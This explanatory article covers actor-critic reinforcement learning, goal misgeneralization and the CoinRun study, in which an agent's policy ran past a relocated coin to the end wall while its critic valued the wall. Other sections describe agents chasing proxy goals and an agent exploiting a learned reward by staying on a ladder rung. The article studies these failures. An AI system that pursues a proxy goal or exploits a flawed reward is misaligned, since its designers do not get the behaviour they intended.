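# Can an agent's policy and its value function have different goals? Theory, evidence and tests

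## How a policy and a value function are trained together

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Many such agents have two trained parts. The policy, or actor, chooses actions, while the value function, or critic, predicts future reward. Both learn from the same reward, but in situations unlike training, the policy can lead the agent to different outcomes from those the value function rates highest. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent for the video game CoinRun that ran past the place its critic rated highest.

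### States, rewards and returns

*Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment and an observation as a partial one. An agent playing a video game usually gets an observation, the pixels on the screen, though papers often use "state" for both. At each step the agent takes an action, such as jumping or stepping left, and the environment moves to a new state. A reward function, written by the designers, then assigns a number to what just happened. In CoinRun, where the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, it receives 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. An episode is a single run of the game from start to finish.

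Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole episode. Most methods shrink later rewards before adding them, multiplying a reward *k* steps away by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, a coin worth 10 that lies twenty steps away adds only about 1.2 to the return. At 0.999, the figure that Langosco and colleagues used, it adds 9.8. One reason for discounting is mathematical convenience, since without it the sum of an endless stream of rewards may grow without limit. Another is the ordinary preference for a reward now over the same reward later. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explains that discounting in effect drops the consequences of an action after about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps for 0.9 and 1,000 for 0.999.

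### The actor and the critic

The actor maps what the agent observes to probabilities over actions. At a pit, for example, it might give "jump" a probability of 0.7, "right" 0.2 and "left" 0.1, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. This randomness helps training because the agent sometimes tries actions to which the actor still gives low probability. In the agents discussed here, the actor is a neural network, and training makes small changes to its parameters.

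The critic maps the same observation to a single number, a prediction of the return from that state onward. The return depends on how the agent will act, so the prediction needs a policy to go with it, and the critic's is the actor's current one. A state just before a difficult jump deserves a high value if the actor usually clears the jump and a low value if it usually falls. The critic therefore has a moving target: as the actor improves, the right values change. (Theorists also define an optimal value function, which gives the return under the best possible policy. The critic in the methods described below does not estimate that one.)

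An agent can learn without a critic, by making every action in a high-scoring episode more likely. But an episode may contain hundreds of actions, some helpful and some harmful, and the total score does not show which were which. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A critic eases it by evaluating each action before the distant reward arrives. Schulman and colleagues (2015) explain that estimates based on a critic are much less noisy than estimates based on whole episodes, but errors in the critic can make them wrong in a consistent direction, and more data will not necessarily fix that.

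### One round of PPO

The main experiments on disagreement between actor and critic used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO repeats a short cycle many times.

First, the agent plays many copies of the game in parallel while the actor stays fixed, and the program stores every observation, action and reward. Langosco and colleagues ran each copy for 256 steps per round and continued until the agent had taken 200 million steps in total.

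Next the program computes an advantage for each action, that is, how much better the action turned out than the critic had predicted for that state. In the simplest version it takes the reward just received, adds the discounted value of the state that came next, and subtracts the value of the state where the agent started:

advantage = *r* + γ*V*(next state) − *V*(state)

Suppose the critic predicts 6 for some state. The agent jumps, receives a reward of 0, and lands in a state for which the critic predicts 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the advantage is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 6 = +3, so the jump was worth 3 more than expected. Because the reward was 0, the +3 comes entirely from the critic's two predictions. If the prediction of 10 is wrong, the actor will learn from that error.

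In practice, PPO usually calculates an action's advantage from more than one step. It adds the one-step advantages of the actions that followed, multiplying the weight by γλ with each step, where λ is a second number between 0 and 1. Langosco and colleagues set λ to 0.95. If the action after the jump had a one-step advantage of −1 and the episode then ended, the jump's advantage would fall from 3 to 3 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 1, or about 2.1. λ controls how much the result depends on the critic. When λ is 0, only the one-step formula remains. When λ is 1 and the episode is complete, the critic's later predictions cancel out, leaving the rewards the agent collected minus the critic's prediction for the state where the action was taken. In their experiments with simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99.

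The third step changes the actor. An action with a positive advantage becomes more likely in the state where the agent took it, and an action with a negative advantage becomes less likely. PPO discourages large changes. Once an action's probability has risen or fallen by a set proportion, commonly 20 per cent, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. For example, if an action has a positive advantage and its old probability was 0.25, there is no further gain once its probability reaches 0.30. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of documentation for the method, notes that this removes the incentive for larger changes but doesn't prevent them, so a policy can still drift too far. The method still made a large difference when the 2017 paper tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result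 scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the 20 per cent setting, but without any mechanism to discourage large changes it averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random.

Last, the program updates the critic. For each stored state, it compares the critic's prediction with the return the agent went on to collect, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. If the critic predicted 6 and the return was 8, the update moves the prediction towards 8.

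Advantages come from the critic as it stood before the update. Schulman and colleagues warned in 2015 against updating the critic first, and the example above shows why. Suppose the critic were refitted so closely to the latest episodes that it gave the first state a value of 9. The advantage of the jump would become 0 + 9 − 9 = 0, and the actor would learn nothing from a move that was better than its usual behaviour. The next round uses the new critic with a slightly different actor.

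### Shared and separate networks

Designers must also decide how much of the network the policy and value function share. In a shared design, one large network turns the screen into learned features, and two small output networks take those features as input, one producing action probabilities and the other a value. In a separate design, the policy and value function each learn their own features. Langosco and colleagues used a shared network for their CoinRun agent, while Schulman and colleagues used separate networks for the seven robot tasks.

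*Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) describes the drawbacks of both shared and separate networks and proposes a compromise. In a shared network, the actor and critic can use features the other has learned, but their training objectives can interfere, since a change that improves the value predictions may make the action probabilities worse. A shared network also needs a single combined objective. PPO uses the actor's objective, minus the critic's squared error times a constant, plus a small bonus for keeping the policy random, and someone has to choose the constants. Separate networks avoid the interference but don't share features. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found that separate actors and critics learn to extract different information from the same screen. A shared network does not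 guarantee that the policy and value function agree either, because they can use the same features differently.

### Two ways to fail outside training

A situation is out of distribution when it differs systematically from those in training. Deployed agents constantly encounter such situations, and they can fail in them in two quite different ways.

Designers might train an agent to reach a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level, then move the coin somewhere else. The agent shows goal misgeneralization if it clears every obstacle but runs past the coin to the right-hand end, whereas falling into the first pit is a capability failure.

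In this example, reaching the coin is the intended goal, which the reward was meant to instil. Moving right is a proxy goal, which coincided with the intended goal throughout training but not later. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent but pursues the proxy, while in a capability failure it stops acting competently towards any goal. Both can happen even when the reward is well written. Here the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, reaching the coin, and the agent never received a reward for moving right itself.

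*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and in training it shared the space with an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around the obstacles and followed the bot, even though it lost reward by doing so and its observations included that loss. An agent that stands still or moves at random in this environment usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas the one that followed the wrong bot ended far below zero. For a case to count as goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving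 the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise they would count it as a capability failure.

The distinction matters in practice because fixing one failure can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and a learned model of reward. Improving the environment model should reduce blunders, but if the reward model is systematically biased, better planning makes the agent more efficient at reaching the wrong outcome.

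Proxy goals survive training when situations that distinguish them from the intended goal are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that, under the standard aim of maximising average reward, a policy that pursues the proxy scores close to the best possible if such situations are rare enough. Training then puts little pressure on the policy to change. Shah and colleagues showed the effect in a small game where the agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby, so gathering shields was useful. In 200-step episodes, they kept gathering shields at the expense of apples, often after the last monster was gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents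 trained on 200-step episodes.

### The three-way question

These definitions treat the agent as a single thing and are based on its behaviour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the same approach on a much larger scale, testing agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. But in an agent with an actor and a critic, either part might keep or lose the intended goal. If both keep it out of distribution, there is nothing to explain. Otherwise, only the critic still tracks it, only the actor does, or neither does.

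Training cannot show which goal each part has learned, because it compares the critic's predictions with real returns, and assigns advantages to the actor's choices, only in states the agent visited. If the coin is always against the right-hand wall, a critic that responds to the coin can make the same predictions, with the same errors, as a critic that responds to the wall. An actor that heads for the coin can likewise collect the same rewards as an actor that heads right. Any pairing of these critics and actors would produce the same training curves, and the differences between them would appear only after somebody moved the coin.

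## What it means for a policy or a value function to have a goal

A policy outputs actions and a value function outputs numbers, so the evidence about their goals comes in different forms. The forum post *Two notions of a goal* makes a similar distinction between a state that an agent acts to bring about, such as eating an ice cream, and a measure of success, such as the reward signal that eating the ice cream produces. Researchers can watch where a policy takes the agent, but for a value function they have only its predictions, and it is less obvious that those amount to a goal at all.

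### Goals inferred from behaviour

Langosco and colleagues take their definition of a goal-directed policy from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that people can explain the same system by its mechanism, which is more helpful for a planet, or by its beliefs and goals, which is more helpful for an animal. *Agents and Devices* turns this into a statistical comparison. It describes a device by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. An observer then uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from behaviour alone, the probability that the system is an agent.

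Langosco and colleagues apply the comparison to trajectories, the records of which states a policy visited and which actions it took. For a trajectory *h* they define two probabilities:

*p*_agent(*h*) = sum over reward functions *R* of *p*(*h* | *R*) × prior(*R*)

*p*_device(*h*) = sum over devices *d* of *p*(*h* | *d*) × prior(*d*)

The device mixture is the average probability of the trajectory under each possible fixed rule, weighted by the prior. The agent mixture is the same kind of average over possible rewards, given some assumption about how a reward-seeker behaves. A common assumption is that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(*R*(*h*)), so it rises exponentially with reward.

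On this definition, a policy has a goal if *p*_agent is larger than *p*_device on average over its trajectories. If the policy also earns little of the intended reward in the new environment, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. The same calculation gives the most likely goal, because the probability of each reward function *R* given the trajectory *h* is proportional to *p*(*h* | *R*) × prior(*R*).

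Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They didn't train any agents for this. Instead they constructed four kinds of trajectory, all from random starting squares:

- In the training case, the trajectory takes the shortest path to a goal on a fixed square.
- For goal misgeneralization, it takes the shortest path to that same square although the goal is now elsewhere.
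- For a robust policy, it takes the shortest path to the goal wherever the goal is.
- For a capability failure, it wanders at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross the route from the original start to the original goal, in which case it follows that route to the end.

Each candidate reward function gave a reward of 1 for reaching one particular square, and all of them had equal prior weight. Each candidate device chose its moves based only on what lay directly ahead (an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal). Both agents and devices could make some random moves.

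| Trajectory | −log *p*_agent | −log *p*_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training case | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation. The misgeneralizing trajectories look just as goal-directed as the robust ones, so we need to look at the reward they earn to tell them apart. The wandering trajectories are explained slightly better as the behavior of a device than as goal-directed behavior.

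Since the researchers wrote the trajectories themselves, the table shows only that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. Applying it to a trained network is much harder. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that a useful prior over rewards is difficult to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in complex environments. They proposed a plausible proxy goal for each of their video-game agents and noted that other proxies might explain the same behaviour.

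Even with more computing power, an observer could not infer an agent's reward from its behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour is consistent with more than one combination of a reward and a way of planning for it. An agent that always goes right may be good at seeking the right-hand end, or it may be seeking the left-hand end and choosing the worst action every time. The paper also showed that favouring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem, so an observer needs some assumption about how competently the agent plans. In the gridworld, that assumption is part of *p*(*h* | *R*), which describes an agent that heads for its goal apart from some random moves. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that avoids every pit and enemy.

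### The reward implied by a critic's values

A critic takes no actions, so there is no trajectory to explain. But its predictions contain information about reward, and a small example shows how to extract it.

Imagine a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 5. In training the coin is in cell 5, reaching it pays 10 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. The actor always goes right. From cell 4 it collects the coin on its next step, so the correct value there is 10. The value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 in cell 3 and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in cell 2.

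Someone who had only these values could work backwards to the reward. The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state after it, and rearranging this gives the implied reward:

implied reward = *V*(state) − γ*V*(next state)

The implied reward for the step from cell 2 to cell 3 is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0. It is also 0 for the step from cell 3 to cell 4, even though cell 4 has the highest value in the corridor. For the step onto the coin it is 10 − 0 = 10, because the episode ends there. These implied rewards equal the true rewards.

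The same rearrangement is common in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers infer a reward from demonstrations. *IQ-Learn* (2021) learns action values *Q*(*s*, *a*), the predicted return after taking action *a* in state *s*, and recovers the reward as *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ*V*(next state). *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains a separate reward network to match the same quantity.

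A PPO critic outputs one value per state, not one per action, which makes its implied rewards easy to misread. The formula is valid only for the steps that the critic's predictions assume the agent will take, which in the training corridor are steps to the right. For a step left, from cell 3 to cell 2, the formula gives 9 − 0.9 × 8.1 = 1.71. This is the reward the agent would have to receive for the step to be no worse than expected, not a reward for moving away from the coin. The agent receives 0, so the advantage of the step is −1.71. Implied rewards are even harder to interpret out of distribution, because the actor may no longer take the steps that the critic's predictions assume.

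An implied reward is not evidence of a goal either. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that any set of action values defines a reward with which it is consistent by construction. Any set of state values also defines implied rewards, so even a network with random weights has them. Implied rewards begin to look like a goal only if they form a recognizable pattern across many levels, such as 10 at the coin and 0 elsewhere.

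### Forecasts and preferences

Even a clear pattern faces a serious objection. A critic forecasts the reward its own actor will collect, but it may prefer nothing, just as a meteorologist can forecast rain without wanting it. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard method in terms of such forecasts.

Now move the coin to cell 1 and leave cell 5 empty. Reaching the coin would still pay 10 and end the episode, but the actor goes right as before, stops at the end of the corridor and collects nothing. Here are the values that three different critics would give:

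| Critic | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust critic | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Critic with the old proxy | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Accurate critic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robust critic still ranks states by the intended goal, so its values rise towards the coin. The critic with the old proxy gives the same values as in training, so they rise towards the right-hand end. The accurate critic predicts that this actor will collect no reward, whichever cell it starts from. All three could have made identical predictions in training.

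The robust critic and the critic with the old proxy both predict 9 at cell 3, because it is two steps from either end. An experimenter who measured only that cell could not tell them apart, and might conclude that the critic had coped well with the change. The experimenter needs values from at least two cells to see which way they rise.

The zeros are just as easy to misinterpret. They are perfect forecasts of the actor's return, so they don't necessarily show indifference to the coin. The robust critic's prediction of 10 in cell 2, by contrast, is wrong by 10. A low value near the coin may therefore reflect the actor's goal and reveal little about the critic's. If the actor went left, an accurate critic would predict 10, 9 and 8.1, as the robust critic does.

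A critic can be both accurate and robust when the actor samples its actions from a set of probabilities, as real actors do. Suppose the actor goes left one time in ten, and stays in cell 5 whenever it tries to go further right. It then occasionally reaches the coin by accident. The correct values are about 1.09 in cell 2, 0.11 in cell 3 and 0.02 in cell 4, so an accurate critic ranks the cells in the same order as the robust critic in the table. This critic is therefore robust too, because the definition of robustness concerns only the ranking. But its value next to the coin is only about 1, where the other critic predicts 10, which shows that it is predicting the reward from reaching the coin by accident.

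A critic's values are not desires, as the objection says, but they can show which features its predictions depend on. In a situation unlike training, the critic has had no returns to fit, so it relies on whichever features accompanied reward before. Its values may rise towards the coin wherever the coin is, which means the feature was the coin, or towards the right-hand end, which means it was something about that end. A critic's "goal" is shorthand for what its values rise towards, and further training may change it. Suppose training continued in the changed corridor while the actor kept going right. PPO would push the robust critic's predictions of 10, 9 and 8.1 towards 0, so they would become more accurate but would no longer rise towards the coin.

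### The lookahead policy

An experimenter can compare an agent's critic directly with its policy by turning the critic's values into behaviour. The lookahead policy does this by taking, at each step, the action that leads to the state the critic values most. In a game, the experimenter can find the possible next states by saving the position, trying each action and restoring the position after each try.

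From cell 3 of the changed corridor, the robust critic's lookahead policy goes left and the old-proxy critic's goes right. The accurate critic's values are tied, so its lookahead policy favors neither direction. Each lookahead policy also produces trajectories, so the agents-and-devices comparison applies to them as it does to an actor's. Langosco and colleagues reasoned similarly when they made CoinRun's end wall permeable and expected an actor that agreed with its critic to stay at the wall.

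Reaching the coin ends the episode, so no future reward remains and the coin's own cell has a value of 0 by convention. From cell 2, a lookahead policy that used this value would compare 0 for the coin with 9 for cell 3 and turn back. It would then go back and forth next to the coin without ever taking it. Adding the true reward for each step would solve the problem, but it would also supply the intended goal that the test is supposed to detect. It is cleaner to stop the test one step short of the coin and observe which way the lookahead policy heads.

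### When values and policy fit the same reward

For one class of agents, theory provides an exact condition for a policy and a value function to belong to the same reward. These agents maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness, known as entropy. A number τ, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. Nachum and colleagues proved that the best policy π and its values *V* satisfy this equation for every state *s* and action *a*, where *s*′ is the state that follows:

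*r* = *V*(*s*) − γ*V*(*s*′) + τ log π(*a* | *s*)

The first two terms are the implied reward, and the third corrects it for the action taken. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so an unlikely action gets a large deduction. This correction removes the error for steps away from the coin.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice with the temperature set to 1. Going left gives a reward of 1, going right gives 0, and either choice ends the episode. The value of the starting state is log(e¹ + e⁰), or about 1.31, which exceeds 1 because it includes the bonus for randomness. The best policy goes left with probability 0.73 and right with probability 0.27. Without the correction, the implied reward would be 1.31 for both actions. Adding the correction recovers the true rewards, 1.31 + log 0.73 = 1 for left and 1.31 + log 0.27 = 0 for right.

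The equation also adds up along any sequence of actions, including ones the agent would never choose, because the values of the states in between cancel. Nachum and colleagues used this property, which they call path consistency, to build a training method that penalizes any gap between the two sides. They also proved the converse, that if the equation holds for every state and action, the policy and values must be optimal for that reward. In one version of their method, a single network learns action values, and both the policy and the state values are calculated from them, so the actor and critic cannot have different goals.

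PPO agents need not satisfy the equation even when training has gone well. A PPO critic predicts an average over the actions its actor might take. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contrasts this "average consistency" of standard actor-critic methods with consistency for each individual action. PPO also includes the randomness bonus, which Langosco and colleagues weighted at 0.01, in the actor's objective but not in the returns that the critic learns to predict. Finally, the equation describes an optimum, which training may never reach. A gap between the two sides of the equation therefore does not prove that a PPO actor and its critic have different goals.

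A perfect fit would be weak evidence of a shared goal unless the reward is fixed in advance. For any critic, and any actor that gives every action some probability, the equation can be used to define a reward for which the pair is optimal. For example, if the robust critic is combined with an actor that goes right 99 per cent of the time, at a temperature of 1, the resulting reward in cell 3 of the changed corridor is about 1.7 for stepping away from the coin and −4.6 for stepping towards it. Formally, the actor and critic share a single goal, but it is so contrived that "the critic tracks the coin and the actor goes right" is a better description. That description is better because it is simpler, not because a calculation requires it.

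### Different values, same best behaviour

Values can also differ without any difference in what the agent should do. Designers often add rewards to guide learning, a practice called reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, they give each state *s* a number φ(*s*), called its potential, and add γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*) to the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are best. MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) explains that this is because the agent gains γφ(*s*′) on entering a state and loses it on the next step. The handout also proves that shaping changes the value of every state by exactly −φ(*s*) whatever the policy, so the same policies still have the highest value.

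Potential-based shaping can reverse a critic's ranking of states. In the corridor with the coin in cell 1, a potential of 1.9 for cell 2, 0 for cell 3 and −1.9 for cell 4 changes the values under the best policy from 10, 9 and 8.1 to 8.1, 9 and 10, the same as those of the critic with the old proxy. The best action in cell 3 is still to go left. Including the shaped reward, going left gives 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 9, while going right gives −0.9 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.29. A lookahead policy that compares only these values would therefore go right and an optimal actor would go left, although both the values and the actor are correct for the same reward.

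Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for agents that learn action values. An agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its initial values. For a broad class of policies, the two agents behave indistinguishably.

Shaping is only one source of ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. To single out one reward, a researcher has to add a convention. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* uses an "anchor" action, which fixes the shaping term.

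This worry is less serious for CoinRun than for agents with elaborate, hand-tuned rewards. CoinRun's reward includes no shaping, and the critic was trained to predict returns from that reward. If the critic's values rise as the agent moves away from a relocated coin, shaping cannot explain the rise.

### Mistaking value for reward

The state that a critic values most need not be the critic's goal. In the training corridor, that state is cell 4, which gives no reward and matters only because it is next to the coin. Treating it as the goal would confuse a means with an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the same confusion in reward functions and shows that even a slight confusion can do great harm.

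Under one definition, a substitute reward confuses reward with value if, apart from shifting and rescaling, it equals (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value function of the best policy. The number β (0 < β ≤ 1) measures the degree of confusion.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to a terminal state, which gives a large reward *M* and then returns it to the common state. The best policy always moves on to the terminal state.

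If *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, a little under 1 per step. Suppose the substitute reward is the same except that it pays 5 in the instrumental state, roughly what a blend with 6 per cent value would give. Under the substitute, staying in that state earns 5 per step, while the circuit earns about 1.03. A policy that maximizes the substitute will therefore stay there for ever, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed minimum degree of confusion, however small, once *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

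Such blends can arise when a system learns a reward from human choices. A common method is to show people pairs of short clips and assume that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people also consider where a clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues model those judgements as reward plus future value. They prove that if the clips are single steps from a shared starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. As an example, they cite an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high for climbing, and the agent stayed on the top rung.

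The lookahead policy that turns back from the coin fails in a similar way. An agent that received the robust critic's values as rewards could collect 10 and 9 in turn by moving between cells 2 and 3 for as long as the episode lasted, and taking the coin would stop these rewards. High values are good evidence of where the critic predicts that reward is within reach, but locating the reward itself requires the implied reward.

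Advantages do not have this defect. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024), who noted that rewarding an agent with the advantages of the best policy does not change which behaviour is best. In a corridor where each action always has the same outcome, this is potential-based shaping with the value function as the potential. With the coin in cell 1, every step left then gives a reward of 0 and every step right gives a negative reward (−1.71 from cell 3), so going back and forth no longer earns any reward. However, Knox and colleagues found that agents performed poorly when the learned reward only approximated those advantages.

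## The CoinRun experiment, where the two parts disagreed

The clearest published case of an actor and a critic favouring different things comes from CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues released the work as a preprint in 2021 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. In 2021 they thought that the actor and critic both favoured the end of the level over the coin, but by 2022 they had evidence that the two had learned different proxies.

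### Moving the coin

A program generated 100,000 training levels. In each one, the agent started on the left and the coin lay at the far right, beside the wall that closes the level. Touching the coin gave a reward of 10. The network received one image at a time and had no memory, so it had no record of a coin that had left the screen. After training, the team placed the coin at a random spot the agent could reach and let the agent play.

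The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and continued to the end of the level. For comparison, the team's conference slides show a capability failure in the same game, which the team produced by changing the contrast of the agent's input images.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, later showed that much of the agent's remaining success was accidental. They trained an agent the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected it in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In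 one of their examples, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random position in some of the training levels. They counted how often agents died or got stuck, and how often they reached the end without the coin. When they moved the coin in only 2 per cent of training levels, agents reached the end without it about a third as often as when it was never moved, according to one forum reader's estimate from the team's graph. The same reader noticed that more agents died or got stuck, and guessed that a few moved coins may be enough to teach an agent that going right is not the whole task, but not enough to teach it the rest. The drop in missed coins shows that this kind of network can learn to pursue the coin, and that the ordinary training levels did not teach it to.

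### A critic that seemed to respond to coins

The team became interested in the critic because of an apparent conflict with earlier work. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had examined a CoinRun agent they trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as Langosco and colleagues trained theirs. Since the coin is the only reward, Hilton's group read the critic's output as the probability of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for each remaining step.

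They then used attribution, a technique that divides a network's output among the features that contributed to it. Their version raises the activity in one hidden layer from zero to its actual level in ten steps and adds up the effect on the value at each step, so the contributions of all the features sum to the total change in value. One feature detected coins, and its contribution was usually positive.

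At one point the critic's estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. For an agent certain to succeed, 95 per cent corresponds to a coin about 51 steps away and 98 per cent to one about 20 steps away, so the mistake raised the estimate as much as moving the coin about 30 steps closer would have.

The shape was next to a wall, which makes the example harder to interpret. Coins and long walls both appeared at the end of every level, and Hilton and colleagues described the ambiguity this creates. If the sight of the end of the level should add 2 points to the value, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three give the same predictions in training, but a coin on its own in the middle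 of a level would add 1, 3 or 0 points respectively.

The coin feature also responded strongly when the agent was running right at full speed, which the original game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent is always in the centre of the image, and during training the coin was always ahead of it, so coins never appeared in the left half and neither the critic nor the actor was trained on images with a coin behind the agent.

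### The first answer, in 2021

Langosco and colleagues ran this published agent on levels with moved coins, and it ignored them, just as their own agent did. The published agent's critic had seemed to value coins, so they asked whether the critic also ignored moved coins or only the policy did.

When the team applied the same attribution tools to images with moved coins, the coin generally no longer made a positive contribution to the value. A single feature had picked out coins before, but now several did, and some of these also picked out buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team called these results somewhat inconclusive. They got a clearer picture by plotting the critic's value over one whole run. The value may have risen a little in response to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. The team concluded in 2021 that the actor and critic had both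 learned to favour the proxy over the coin.

One run is weak evidence, and a reader on the forum asked whether the team had tried others. Another commenter found weaknesses in the attribution results. The published agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, but the levels with moved coins came from a later version, which does not display the agent's speed. The coin's contribution might have shrunk because the game looked different, not because the coin had moved. The team had also used the moved-coin images to choose which features to examine, so they might have missed a coin feature that still affected the value, but less strongly.

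The commenter also pointed out that a smaller contribution could have two causes. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, which would mean the network has trouble recognizing it. Or the early layers might respond as before while the later layers give the coin less weight, which would mean the network recognizes the coin but no longer predicts reward from it. Only the second would be evidence about what the critic values.

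### The value of 950 images

In the published paper, Langosco and colleagues measured the critic more directly. They collected 950 images, grouped them by stage of the level, and compared the average value the critic assigned to images with and without a coin. The coin had no discernible effect on that value.

Grouping the images by stage was important because values rise during a level even if coins don't affect the critic's output. If success is certain and the discount factor is 0.999, the value is about 9.0 when the coin is 100 steps away and 10 when it is one step away. If most of the images with coins came from late in the level, a comparison that ignored stage could make the coin look valuable when only the agent's progress had raised the values.

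The same narrow range makes a small effect easy to miss. If values within one stage typically varied by 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the experimenter compared 100 images with a coin to 100 without, the difference between the averages would have a margin of error of nearly 3 points. That is about the size of the jump Hilton and colleagues saw when their network responded to a background shape as if it were a coin. A null result is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect of the coin than against a small one.

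Still, a robust or accurate critic should have given higher values to images with a coin within easy reach. In the test by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent that ignored the coin collected it in more than half of the levels by running into it. A coin just ahead therefore raised even this actor's expected reward. The objection that a critic forecasts reward without preferring anything does not explain the result, because the critic's forecasts were also wrong.

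The paper also includes attribution maps, which show how strongly the critic's value would respond to a slight change in each pixel. In both training and test levels, the value was very sensitive to the end wall and occasionally to the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. Langosco and colleagues used only the size of these effects because the direction was often hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws kill the agent but sometimes appeared to raise the value. From the maps alone, they concluded that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, though the coin might matter somewhat. The comparison of images with and without a coin is better evidence, because the maps measure sensitivity to tiny changes in colour rather than the effect of removing the coin.

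### Through the wall

By this point the critic appeared to track the wall and the actor appeared to head right. Both goals would leave the agent pressed against a solid wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to tell them apart. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, but the actor took the agent through it in all 114 cases.

The agent passed through the wall in all 114 trials, so we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is at least about 97 per cent. This estimate uses the rule of three: if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Here the event is failing to pass through the wall, and 3/114 is 2.6 per cent. An agent that passed through 97.4 per cent of the time would still have a perfect record in about one in twenty sets of 114 trials.

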